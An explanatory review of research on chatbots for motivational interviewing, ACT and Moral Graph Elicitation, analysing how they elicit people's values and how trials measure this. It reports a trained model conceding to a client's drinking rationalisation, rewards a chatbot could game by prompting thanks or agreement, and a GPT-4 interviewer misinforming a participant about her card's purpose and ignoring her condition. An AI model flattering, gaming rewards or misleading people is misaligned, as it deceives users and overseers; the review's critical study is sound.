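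Before training, all three models were far more likely to confront a client than to give way. After they were trained against confrontation, another language model compared each new reply with the original model's reply to the same client, with no labels showing which was which. The last two columns give the share of comparisons the trained model won, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.50 means no change.

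| Model | Confronted the client before training | Gave way before training | Goal persistence after training | Attunement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 0.39 | 0.51 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Goal persistence fell in all nine training runs, three for each model. Chen and colleagues explain that the remarks that push a client also keep the conversation on the subject, so a model that makes fewer of them also strays more. On Qwen3, the share of replies containing phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31 to 22 per cent. In one test context, a client insisted that he spread his five or six beers over an evening. The original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. The trained version told him "That's a good point"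 and agreed that the total mattered less than how he drank it.

That reply is clearly worse, but the average change was small. Qwen3's mean goal persistence stayed at 2.9 out of 3 and its attunement rose only from 2.3 to 2.4, so the difference was clear only in side-by-side comparisons. Some loss of persistence may be harmless. When the researchers scored real therapists' replies in AnnoMI, replies from poor sessions had slightly higher goal persistence than replies from good ones (1.95 against 1.66) and much lower attunement (0.49 against 1.56).

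Training against giving way changed very little, which makes sense if the models rarely gave way to begin with. The evidence for two of the models is thin, because the researchers could collect only 20 training pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama. Chen and colleagues conclude that a counsellor's training should penalize both failures. But when they tried this on Qwen3, with the rejected replies split evenly between the two, the model still scored 0.42 for persistence and 0.58 for attunement.

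### One sentence in the prompt

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3 without training it, adding a sentence to its prompt that instructed it to reflect the client's position and honour their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. Attunement rose to 0.81, compared with 0.61 with training. Goal persistence was 0.45, which was not a significant fall from 0.50.

The claim that the prompt did not reduce persistence is a little stronger than the data allow. It rests on 142 comparisons, while the figure for the trained Qwen3 pools 426, and one of that model's three runs also showed no significant fall on its own. The prompt also asked for both attunement and persistence, whereas the training penalized only one failure. Still, the prompt raised attunement far more than the training did, with at most a similar loss of persistence. Loosening the training by lowering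 β to 0.05 raised attunement to 0.73 but reduced persistence to 0.26.

All these scores depend on automatic judges. Three people with counselling training checked a sample and barely agreed about goal persistence (kappa 0.13), partly because one of them gave high marks to pushy replies. When a comparison produced a winner, their majority view matched the judge's choice 76 per cent of the time on persistence and 71 per cent on attunement. The test also stopped after one reply, so it would count against a good counsellor who may concede a point now in order to return to it later. Larger models may behave differently.

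An interviewer trained on user approval would learn to avoid whatever its users disliked. If they disliked being challenged but didn't mind the interviewer giving way, their ratings would resemble the training set in which only confrontation was rejected. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on people's preferences agreed with them too readily, but don't claim that this is the same fault as giving way to a client. A developer who wanted a gentler interviewer might do better to try adding a sentence to the prompt before turning to training.

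### What users approve of

Users may reward something other than gentleness. In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, Zeng and Nakano (2025) paid 192 people to discuss something they wanted to change with one of four chatbots. All four ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The simplest was prompted only with five excerpts from professional MI sessions to imitate. The most structured kept a record of the user's goals, problems, past attempts and plans, and chose the purpose of each reply by looking up similar moments in professional sessions.

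The structured chatbot followed MI much more closely. Questions and reflections made up 87 per cent of its sentences, compared with 12 per cent for the plain one. The plain chatbot tried to persuade people without permission in about 10 per cent of its sentences, and the structured one never did. Yet users of the plain chatbot felt the most motivated to change and thought it offered the most practical solutions.

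Zeng and Nakano see this as overreliance on AI, in which people prefer a ready answer to the effort of thinking. Their transcripts suggest that the users also had a reasonable complaint. One user who wanted to practise conversation asked the structured chatbot for ideas or an opinion at least seven times before it made a suggestion. Twice in a row it repeated the user's own plan of practising for five or ten minutes at a time. MI counsellors may give advice with permission, and this user had repeatedly asked for it.

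Lay ratings were therefore a poor guide to treatment fidelity, since people preferred the chatbot that broke the rules. Nobody checked whether users went on to change anything, so we don't know whether the ratings were also a poor guide to which chatbot helped more. When people could choose any topic, they made an average of 3.9 statements of change talk per session with each chatbot. But 83 per cent of these statements followed advice in sessions with the plain chatbot, compared with 1 per cent in sessions with the structured one. One user said "I could try a boiled egg" just after the plain chatbot had suggested boiled eggs. She may well have meant it, but we learn little from the remark about why she wanted to eat better.

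That conversation would have failed as an interview about values. The chatbot asked no questions in its first ten replies. In that time, the user told it that she was a busy single mother who liked dates and disliked celery, but not what a better diet would mean to her. The structured chatbot kept pressing, and eventually led the user who wanted to be a better conversationalist to imagine how speaking well could transform life "socially, financially etc." An interviewer trained to maximize motivation ratings like these would probably learn to suggest menus rather than ask about values. Developers could instead ask people to rate the accuracy of the written record, although people may also approve of a flattering record.

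### Rewarding a chatbot for the values it brings out

Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, trained a chatbot to bring out particular values in people who were upset. It uses a fixed list of 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity. Before each reply, one model picks up to three values for the person to express next, and a second model drafts a message meant to encourage those values. Both models learned from conversations on a Reddit forum where people share their troubles. A third model, based on Meta's Llama-3-8B from 2024, decides whether to use the draft and writes the reply.

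Kim and colleagues trained this third model with the same kind of preference optimization, but they chose the preferred reply by counting values:

Reward = N₁ + N₂ + N₃

N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the numbers of target values that appear in the person's next three messages, in order. Suppose the target values for Ray are achievement and caring. If one reply leads him to express both in his next message and caring again in the one after, it scores 3 points. If another leads him to express neither, it scores 0, and training makes the first reply more likely.

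The training had a modest effect. The target values appeared in the next message 72 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 69 per cent for untrained Llama when both received the same targets and drafts. Two psychologists, both co-authors, praised the chatbot for validating people's difficulties and pointing out what was good in their situation. They recommended that it also encourage people to say what a value means to them.

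This may be good emotional support, but it would be circular as value elicitation. The chatbot chooses a value, writes a reply to bring it out and is rewarded when the client expresses it. If the chatbot praises Ray for managing two days without a cigarette and he then says he is proud of himself, the system records that it has successfully brought out the value of achievement, whether or not achievement matters much to him. A counsellor who selectively reflects change talk at least has to wait for the client to say something first.

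The automatic classifier that counts the values may also mistake politeness for values. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a person says "Yes, I accept your thought, and it gives me support" and thanks the supporter. The classifier found caring, personal security and tolerance in this reply, which could equally be politeness. A chatbot trained on this reward might therefore learn to make people agree with it and thank it, much as one trained on approval would. The same problem affects the finding that led the researchers to build the system. In an existing collection of support conversations, people whose distress fell most expressed more values in their last four messages than other people did (7.9 against 6.5), but people who feel better also have more reason to give thanks, which the classifier may count as expressing values.

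### Simulated clients

Kim and colleagues trained and tested their chatbot in conversations with GPT-4o-mini, which played the person in distress. Simulated clients cost little, and a bad counsellor can't hurt them. Human judges found the simulated clients at least as natural as real people seeking support, but a client who sounds natural can still be much too easy to persuade.

In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested counsellors on 83 simulated smokers based on people who had talked to MIBot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, played both the smokers and the counsellors. In the usual set-up, the simulated smoker's whole profile is in the prompt from the start. With this set-up, a counsellor instructed to be persuasive and confrontational obtained a commitment to change in 89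 per cent of conversations, compared with 94 per cent for a counsellor using MIBot's prompt.

The researchers then built stricter simulated smokers, which reveal at most one new fact per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for it. They discuss next steps only after the counsellor has drawn out both sides of the smoker's ambivalence and then enough change talk. If the counsellor argues, they either defend their smoking or refuse to open up. With these smokers, the confrontational counsellor never succeeded, and MIBot's prompt succeeded in 23 per cent of conversations. A third counsellor succeeded in 99 per cent, but it had access to the simulation's signals about the smoker's progress.

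The stricter test separates the counsellors well, partly because its designers built MI's theory into the client's rules. Those rules make a confrontational counsellor fail, so its failure is not evidence that it would fail with a real smoker. The easy successes in the first test are more informative because they show that a simulated client may go along with almost anyone. Kim and colleagues used a different model and a different kind of conversation, but their chatbot's success at bringing out values could be partly due to the same compliance.

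A simulated client's one real advantage for value elicitation is that researchers know what is in its profile, so they can count which facts an interviewer finds and which it misses. In the stricter test, MIBot's prompt drew out 90 per cent of the smokers' barriers to quitting but only 32 per cent of their motivations. But the simulated smokers also made things up. With MIBot as the counsellor, 47 per cent of their remarks in the stricter test and 55 per cent in the ordinary one contained facts that were not in the profile visible to them, compared with 7 per cent for real smokers. The comparison favours the real smokers, because Zhu and colleagues had drawn the profiles from those same conversations. Even so, an interviewer tested this way could get credit for uncovering a value that GPT-5.2 had just invented.

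## Chatbots for acceptance and commitment therapy, and the trials of values clarification

MIBot asks smokers what matters to them so that it can find reasons for quitting. A chatbot for ACT has to ask every user, because its later exercises build on the answer. In trials of ACT chatbots, researchers have mostly tested whether people keep using the chatbots and feel better afterwards. When they have measured anything about values, it has been how well people think they are living by their values, rather than how well the chatbot drew those values out.

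### A virtual coach for veterans in pain

Coach Anne is an animated character on a website, with a synthetic voice and matching gestures and facial expressions. Psychologists at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Bedford, Massachusetts, and their colleagues developed the programme for US veterans with chronic pain. People in constant pain often give up activities for fear of making it worse. Inactivity then weakens their muscles, they become frustrated and hopeless, and the pain takes over more of their lives. ACT tries to interrupt this cycle by helping them return to activities they value while still in pain. In their plan for a trial of the programme, *An Online Acceptance and Mindfulness Intervention for Chronic Pain in Veterans* (2023), Reilly, Kathawalla and colleagues therefore predicted little or no change in pain severity.

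The programme has seven weekly sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. In the first, Coach Anne asks about the veteran's pain and past treatments, explains ACT, and asks about his values and goals so that he can set a goal for the week. The second covers pain management and the thoughts he says keep him from a meaningful life. The third introduces acceptance and mindfulness through metaphors and another veteran's story, and includes an exercise linked to the values he named in the first session. The fourth teaches cognitive defusion. In the fifth, he draws up a "willingness hierarchy" and uses it to choose a goal that will involve some discomfort but serves his values. The sixth deals with whatever might stop him from acting, and the seventh reviews the goals he has reached. Each session opens five days after he finishes the previous one, to give him time to practise.

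So the programme asks the veteran what he values near the start, in a short session that also covers several other things, and then relies on his answer for weeks. Suppose he has just spent ten minutes describing his back and says that he values his health. He might have said something else on another day, but the exercises in weeks three and five will start from health. The published outline doesn't include asking him again. This would be a poor way to compile a record of his values, but it may do little harm in therapy, since a man who walks further each week for his health will probably benefit even if he cares more about his workshop.

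The dialogue is largely scripted. In the plan, veterans reply to Coach Anne by choosing among written options, each of which leads to a different response. In the version the researchers eventually tested, veterans could also type their own answers. Veterans who choose the same options have much the same conversation, which makes their answers easier to compare. But a list of options also suggests what sort of answer is normal, and a veteran in a hurry may choose the nearest one.

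One user, a veteran, praised the way the programme combined the goals he had set himself with "the other established goals coach Anna [sic] had for me". Someone in pain may want a coach who proposes goals. But values in ACT are by definition freely chosen by the client, and an elicitor would need to know which goals came from the veteran.

### What the pilot trial found

*Virtual Coach–Guided Online Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Reilly, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 20 veterans to the programme and 22 to a waiting list. Those on the waiting list continued any treatment they were already having, received a handout about other pain treatments at the hospital, which they were free to try, and could use the website after the study. The veterans were 54 years old on average, most were white men, and they rated their pain at about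 7 out of 10. Each could earn up to $200 for completing the surveys.

Five of the 42 dropped out, fewer than the 30 per cent the researchers had expected. Of the 19 who used the website, 12 completed at least five sessions and 10 completed all seven. A software fault released sessions at the wrong times for five users, at least two of whom stopped because they could not continue. Users rated the website's ease of use at an average of 80 out of 100, on a scale where a score over 68 is better than average. One veteran thought the survey questions about whether Coach Anne liked or respected him were silly, because he knew she wasn't real. Another, who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), wanted something to steady him at the end of a session that had brought up old memories.

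The researchers compared each group's scores before the programme and in week seven. The table gives the median, or middle, score on the measures that bear most closely on ACT, along with pain and depression:

| Measure | Coach Anne, before | Coach Anne, week 7 | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain severity | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Gap between importance of values and success in living by them | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
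| Acceptance of pain | 66 | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Avoidance of uncomfortable activities | 36.5 | 39.5 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| Depression | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 18.5 |

The waiting-list group showed no significant changes. Among the veterans who used Coach Anne, acceptance of pain rose clearly and depression fell slightly. Their pain did not change significantly, as the researchers had predicted. The veterans also rated how important six areas of life, such as family and work, were to them, and how successfully they were living by their values in each. The gap between these ratings did not change significantly either.

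The rise in acceptance is the most promising result, but it is hard to interpret. By chance, the veterans given Coach Anne began with much lower acceptance than the waiting-list group, and seven weeks later they had reached the level at which that group started. Part of the rise may therefore be regression to the mean, as with MIBot's smokers. Reilly and colleagues also tested only whether each group had changed, not whether one had changed more than the other. Even if the change is significant in one group and not in the other, the difference between the two changes may not be significant.

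The acceptance questionnaire has two parts, which measure how far people get on with their lives despite pain and how willing they are to experience it. Only scores on the first part rose significantly. The trial had no overall measure of psychological flexibility, the quality that ACT aims to build, and the closest measures gave mixed results. Veterans reported being more engaged in life, but they also reported a slight, non-significant increase in avoidance and about the same distance from their values as before. Perhaps they had become more active without doing more of what they valued most. Or perhaps seven weeks was too short, or the sample too small, for the change to show up on the values questionnaire.

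A feasibility trial can't settle this, because it is designed to test whether a larger trial would work. This one showed that veterans would sign up, at four or five a month instead of the expected two or three, and that nearly all of them would fill in the surveys. It also exposed the software fault before the researchers spent money on a larger study. But Reilly and colleagues calculated that they would need 125 participants, three times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had planned not to report effect sizes, because estimates from so few people would be too imprecise. The disappointing results call for the same caution, because a group of 20 is too small to show either that Coach Anne cures depression or that it fails to bring people closer to their values.

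### Kai and the students

A trial of another chatbot, Kai, was more than twenty times as large. Kai works through ordinary messaging apps and offers guided exercises, journalling, daily questions about mood and free-form conversation. Its methods come from ACT, cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness, positive psychology and dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Software scans the messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the messages it flags.

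Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students in 2025 to twelve weeks of the chatbot Kai, twelve weeks of in-person group therapy, or a waiting list. Anxiety, measured on a 0-to-21 questionnaire, fell about 2.2 points more with Kai than in either of the other groups. Depression fell 2.0 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. Well-being also improved more with Kai than in either of the other groups, but PTSD symptoms did not differ.

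*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain these differences. It describes a trial with the same three groups and 977 students. The two reports are so alike that they probably cover many of the same students, so they should not count as two independent successes for Kai. In the second report, average anxiety scores fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai's users and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 on the waiting list. More than half of the difference between the two groups therefore came from students on the waiting list becoming more anxious.

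Kai still helped the students if it kept their anxiety from rising during a period of national stress. But anxiety also rose to 8.7 in the therapy groups, which means group therapy did no better than no treatment, so Kai's advantage over human therapists on anxiety is less impressive than it sounds. Its advantage in well-being is more convincing, since well-being rose from 55 to 61 with Kai and barely changed in group therapy.

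All the results are self-reported, and only 64 per cent of the 977 students completed the questionnaires again three months after the programme ended. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that the lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, and that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek ordinary therapy. That could mean that they no longer needed it, or that some of them were putting off help they needed.

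None of the trial's five main outcomes concerned values. A student who did an ACT exercise with Kai may have worked out what she wanted from her degree, but her scores for anxiety and life satisfaction would not show what that was. They also would not show whether she had done that exercise or spent the twelve weeks challenging negative thoughts.

### Two language models trained or prompted for ACT

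Other developers have tested language models as ACT therapists without real clients. For *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Another model, Mistral Large, wrote 100 imaginary therapy sessions, playing both patient and therapist, and Tahir kept the 50 that he rated highest for empathy and fidelity to ACT. He trained some copies of Llama to imitate these sessions and others by a preference method related to the one Chen and colleagues used. Half the models in each group also wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

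Tahir tested these models and the original Llama in sessions with 150 simulated patients played by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The models that had learned from preferences scored about 29.5 for fidelity to ACT, compared with 26 to 27 for the original Llama. Training Llama by imitation lowered its score to 22, or to 25 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out reasoning made no difference to the other models. Tahir suggests that ACT depends more on how a therapist responds than on what she says, so a model that copies the wording of 50 sessions learns the less important part.

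A version of Mistral Large, further trained on people's ratings of such sessions, also did the scoring. This could have biased the scores towards therapists that sounded like Mistral Large, but the models that imitated its sessions scored poorly, which is evidence against the simplest form of that bias. The scores do not show that a human client would have noticed any difference between the models.

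The method also lost the chief advantage of simulated patients, because the profiles contained no values for the therapist to find. Tahir drew each profile from lists of demographic details, clinical problems, social circumstances and styles of interaction, so a patient could be a grieving intellectual who argued with everything. If the therapist asked what he valued, GPT-5 mini would have made up an answer.

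*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app from ETH Zurich and the University of Lucerne in which an animated therapist composes its replies with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, analyses each of the client's remarks and stores the results for a supervising clinician. It checks for signs of ACT's six processes and their opposites, so it can label a remark "values" or "unclear values", with an intensity rating and a brief explanation. The app explores all six processes until it has found at least one sign of each, then concentrates on those where the client seems least flexible.

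The labels could help a therapist quickly see that a client talks often about failure and rarely about what he wants. They are less suited to recording the values themselves. If Ray, the invented smoker, said he wanted his daughter to see him on the touchline, the app might label the remark "values" with high intensity. It might label his wish for ten minutes of quiet the same way, and only the brief explanations or the original messages would show the difference.

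The app also keeps a list of up to 100 facts about each client, from which the designers deliberately exclude opinions and feelings. In one example, the client says, "I don't like living in a shared apartment anymore", and the app records only that he lives in a shared apartment. A clinician may well want the bare fact, but someone trying to elicit the client's values would also record that he no longer likes living there.

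Kamber and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's replies using transcripts of 45 real ACT sessions, conducted in German with 15 clients. They selected moments of strong emotion and had the model write what the therapist might have said next. Eleven mental health professionals then compared ten of its replies with the therapist's own, without knowing which was which. They rated the model's replies 5.3 out of 7 on average and the therapist's 3.5. They also judged 90 per cent of the model's replies consistent with ACT, compared with 38 per cent of the therapist's.

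The second comparison is odd, because the transcripts came from a study in which the therapy had worked very well. Either effective ACT therapists spend most of their time on something other than ACT, or a reply taken out of its session is a poor sample of what they do. Kamber and colleagues suggest the first explanation, that the therapists may have been flexibly mixing in other methods. They think the test's format probably explains the model's higher ratings in general. Therapists use half-sentences, nods and tone of voice, which a transcript conveys poorly, and across all 320 test moments their replies averaged 30 words, compared with 84 for GPT-5.2. Two of the eleven professionals also said they had known nothing about ACT beforehand. No client ever answered the model, which was also true of the Indian study of MI by Jha and colleagues. Kamber and colleagues also did not check whether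 the labels for values were accurate.

| System | How it produces replies | Who took part in the test | What researchers measured about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach Anne | Largely scripted | 42 veterans, 20 of them using the programme | Gap between importance and success in six areas of life |
| Kai | Guided exercises and free conversation | 995 students, 336 of them using Kai | Nothing among the main outcomes |
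| Tahir's models | Llama 3.2 3B with further training | Simulated patients only | Nothing |
| Mind Companion | GPT-5.2 with prompts and extracts from ACT textbooks | Eleven professionals rating single replies | Nothing |

### Why a whole programme hides the work of its parts

If a trial with 125 veterans found that Coach Anne brought people closer to living by their values, the cause could be the questions about values in week one, the acceptance exercises, the weekly goals, or the telephone calls in which staff asked how things were going. Veterans on the waiting list received none of these, so the comparison would show only their combined effect. The problem is worse for Kai, because ACT is only one of its several components.

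Researchers can isolate the values exercise by giving one group the whole programme and another group everything except that exercise. Even then, the result depends on what else the programme contains. Imagine four groups of veterans and a scale on which higher scores mean a fuller life:

| Group | Average gain (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Neither exercise | 0 |
| Values exercise only | 1 |
| Acceptance exercises only | 3 |
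| Both | 8 |

For veterans who do nothing else, the values exercise is worth 1 point. For those who also practise acceptance, it is worth 8 − 3 = 5 points. ACT's theory predicts a pattern like this because the therapy asks people to accept pain for the sake of something they value, and without that purpose they are only enduring it. A trial of the values exercise alone could therefore underestimate its effect within the therapy. A trial that tested only the combined therapy would find the total of 8 points but would not show how the two exercises produced it.

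Such trials also have to be large. The number of participants that a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect it is looking for:

Participants needed ∝ 1 ÷ (size of effect)²

If the whole programme has a medium effect, which takes 125 people to detect, and the values exercise accounts for half of that effect, then comparing the programme with and without the exercise would take four times as many people, or 500. This helps explain why developers with a new chatbot test the whole programme first.

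Han and Kim's meta-analysis of internet-based ACT suggests that people may become more psychologically flexible without living more by their values. In seven trials, ACT improved psychological flexibility by 0.60 of a standard deviation compared with other active programmes. Its advantage in valued living disappeared against such programmes, though only two trials made that comparison. Han and Kim excluded four studies because they tested only one component of ACT. That was reasonable for a review of the whole therapy, but studies of that kind could show what each component does.

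### Fifty trials of values clarification

Trials of values exercises outside a full course of therapy come closer to isolating the effect of those exercises. *The well-being and ill-being impacts of values clarification* (Napier and Mangat, 2026) reviewed 50 randomised trials with 12,634 participants. Participants were encouraged to select values, reflect on them and, in some cases, act on them.

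Positive emotion, a sense of connection with other people, a sense of meaning, and valued living improved most consistently compared with control groups. Life satisfaction, self-esteem, anxiety and depression were the least likely to improve. Napier and Mangat conclude that values clarification can improve well-being, but they rate most of the studies as low to moderate in quality. An improvement can also be consistent across trials but so small that participants hardly notice it.

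The pattern makes sense. Someone who has just written about her children or her music has been thinking about things she loves, which could easily raise her mood and sense of meaning. Life satisfaction depends on her circumstances as a whole, including her job and rent, which half an hour of reflection doesn't change. Depression and anxiety may need more treatment than a values exercise provides, and healthy volunteers also have less depression to reduce.

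Kai improved anxiety, depression and life satisfaction, three of the four outcomes that Napier and Mangat found values exercises least likely to improve. The veterans who used Coach Anne became slightly less depressed but no closer to living by their values, which is nearly the reverse of what Napier and Mangat found. If either programme works, its values exercises may not be the main reason. This is a guess based on comparing very different people and questionnaires, and a trial that leaves the exercises out would be a better test.

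The benefits were more consistent when people were encouraged to act on their values or to set goals that matched them. Therapists would expect this, because ACT pairs values with committed action. But trials that include action may also last longer, offer more support or attract more motivated volunteers, any of which could have improved the results. A better test would randomly assign people within a single trial either to reflect on their values or to reflect and then act on them. Action might also help for reasons unrelated to values. For example, a depressed man who decides to see more of his friends, and does, may feel better because he is getting out of the house.

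The review also changes how to read McLoughlin and Roche's complaint that there is "virtually no research" on helping people work out what their values are. The field now has 50 randomised trials of values clarification, but the outcomes that Napier and Mangat examined concern how people feel and how they think they are living. A trial can test a values exercise thoroughly on those outcomes without measuring whether the participants chose the right values.

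### Feeling better and being right

A hypothetical trial illustrates the difference between the two questions. Researchers ask 200 students to choose their most important value from a list. Half then spend fifteen minutes writing about why it matters to them, and the other half about what they did the day before. A week later, the first group reports more positive emotion and a stronger sense of meaning. Because the researchers assigned the students to groups at random, they can reasonably conclude that writing about values improved the students' well-being.

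They cannot conclude that the students had identified their values correctly. One student may have chosen "family" because it came first on the list and seemed a decent choice. She then wrote about the grandmother she loves, and the happy memory improved her well-being. It would have helped just as much if she cares most about the novel she is writing in secret. Another may have chosen "courage" because it flattered him. Thinking of himself as brave for fifteen minutes could cheer him up whether or not he ever behaves bravely.

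A different control group would make the trial more informative. The other half of the students could write about a value they had ranked near the bottom, for the same length of time and just as warmly. If those who wrote about their top value still did better, a pleasant writing task could not explain the difference, and the ranking would have captured something about them. That result would show only that the students could tell a value they cared about from one they did not. It would not establish that the top value was the right one, and it is much harder to describe what one cares about precisely enough to guide somebody else's advice.

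Measures of valued living do not show whether a chatbot helped people recognize their own values or steered them toward others. People rate how well they are living by whatever values they have in mind. Suppose that Ray decides, after talking to a chatbot, that he values fitness most. He takes up running, sticks to it, and honestly reports that he is living by his values far more than before, so his score goes up. His score would go up in the same way if he took up fitness mainly because the chatbot kept returning to the subject.

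Still, if people who act on values they don't hold eventually find the effort hollow, lasting well-being would be some evidence that they had chosen well. Cancer patients who held values out of guilt or shame had lower well-being, which fits this idea. But the hollowness may take years to appear, as it did for the invented woman who became a doctor to please her father, and a trial that measures people after a few weeks would miss it. Many things besides values affect how people feel over several years.

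A person can feel worse after working out what he values. Wilson and colleagues saw clients lower their importance ratings as they noticed how little they lived by their values, presumably because noticing this hurt. If an interviewer helped Ray to see that he had missed most of his daughter's childhood, he might understand accurately what he cares about and still score lower for well-being. A developer who selected interviewers by how well people felt afterwards would prefer one that had steered Ray towards a more comfortable answer.

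## Moral Graph Elicitation: a chatbot interview meant to guide an AI's behaviour

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about what an AI system should consider when it answers a difficult question, and records each person's value. Other participants then compare the recorded values. Unlike the ACT chatbots, the method has no therapeutic aim. Klingefjord and colleagues developed it at the Meaning Alignment Institute with funding from OpenAI. In 2023 they tried it, with GPT-4 as the interviewer, on 500 people recruited to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They published the full study in 2024.

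Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework when he spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The chatbot asked participants what ChatGPT should take into account when answering, and they did not have to write the answer themselves. The researchers chose this approach because they expected people who disagree about abortion to agree more about how to treat someone deciding whether to have one.

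### What counts as a value

The researchers start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". In their example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs a place that is open that evening and intimate enough for a proper conversation. Either criterion can rule out a restaurant, but only intimacy reflects a value, because it is part of what the person cherishes about friendship.

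Klingefjord and colleagues turn this definition into an interview by asking people what they pay attention to when they make choices they find meaningful. A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to. Three people who say they value honesty could have different cards. One looks for weak points in her evidence, another for ways his listener might misunderstand him, and a third for the bodily sense that she means what she is saying.

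If Ray, the invented smoker, talked to this chatbot, his card might list "moments when my daughter looks up to see who has come" and "signs that she would rather I kept quiet about the score", rather than "family". An assistant could use that card to advise another parent. This definition of a value resembles the one in ACT, which also excludes money and bare labels. But ACT therapists ask how a person wants to act, while the card describes what Ray notices. He could notice all these things at the few matches he attends.

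### One interview, from slogan to card

The chatbot uses its four questioning strategies roughly in order. It usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to, and if the answer is a slogan or a rule, it looks for the good thing behind it. For example, someone who says the girl should talk to her local religious leader may want her to have wise people in her life who know her. If the person can't answer, the chatbot can ask for a personal story, and if none comes to mind, it can ask about somebody the person admires.

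Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete transcript. In an automated rating, the participant's first answer ranked as the most ideological response to the abortion question. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked for a story about a decision she had made based on these beliefs, and she replied with a commandment. When it asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant, when she was a student and already a Christian, and that she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

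No questionnaire discussed earlier would have brought out that answer. Over the next few messages she said that her faith had matured and that she now thinks about how others would feel. She remembered being scared and not thinking through the consequences. All of this could help an assistant talking to a frightened girl.

The chatbot next had to check that the things she attended to mattered to her in themselves. She had mentioned looking to the Bible for guidance, and it asked whether this made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, almost in the chatbot's own words. The questions were closed and suggested their answers. They were also a poor check, because if she looks to the Bible to feel more confident, her reason is at least partly instrumental.

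The chatbot then produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. Its list includes "feelings of loyalty and blessing", though she had mentioned neither. The card omits her fear and her concern for other people's feelings.

When the chatbot asked if the card was accurate, she answered "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot said that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, and asked if she was satisfied with it. She said no. It explained again that the aim was to learn how ChatGPT should talk to her, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. Participants are supposed to be able to edit a card until they are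 satisfied, but she stated her condition three times and the transcript shows no change to the card.

The chatbot's reassurance was also untrue. In *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, the researchers say they want a single model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people all over the world. Her card contributed to that shared model. Developers may well decide that an assistant should not favour Christians, but they could make that decision openly when they combine people's values. Instead, the chatbot misinformed her about what her card was for, then left her condition out of it.

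### Stories and votes

A collection of cards does not determine which card a model should use, so Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which values are wiser than others in a given context. They define one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other one, or balance it against something else that matters.

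Few people could apply this definition to two cards alone, so GPT-4 writes a story for each pair. It first states what both values are really about, then what the person came to understand, and finally how each item on the old card changed. One story for the parenting question concerns discipline and curiosity. The narrator used to force himself through routines and felt exhausted. Then he talked to a friend about astronomy, read about it for hours without needing discipline, and concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable way to achieve things. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

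If most voters say yes, the researchers add a link from the old value to the new one, labelled with its context, such as "when motivation is an issue". The cards and links form the moral graph. Some pairs get no link. For instance, participants did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because someone who moves from one to the other has started to care about something different.

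The researchers rank the values with PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose voters agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and that an invented third value, taking an interest in the boy's games, is wiser than curiosity. Nobody has compared the third value with discipline. In a simple version of PageRank, every value starts with the same base score, here 1, and also receives 85 per cent (the conventional setting) of the score of any value that voters thought less wise:

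Discipline = 1

Curiosity = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

Interest in his games = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

Interest in his games and curiosity have one link each, so they would tie if the researchers only counted links. PageRank puts interest in his games first because its link comes from a value that also has support. A value that links to several wiser ones splits the support it passes on among them. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then asking the people named, and so on.

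The method assumes that people who accept each step would also accept the steps taken together. The researchers say this seems to hold for one step but needs more study. In the example, a parent might agree with both votes and still think that a boy who never does his homework needs discipline more than he needs a father who plays computer games with him.
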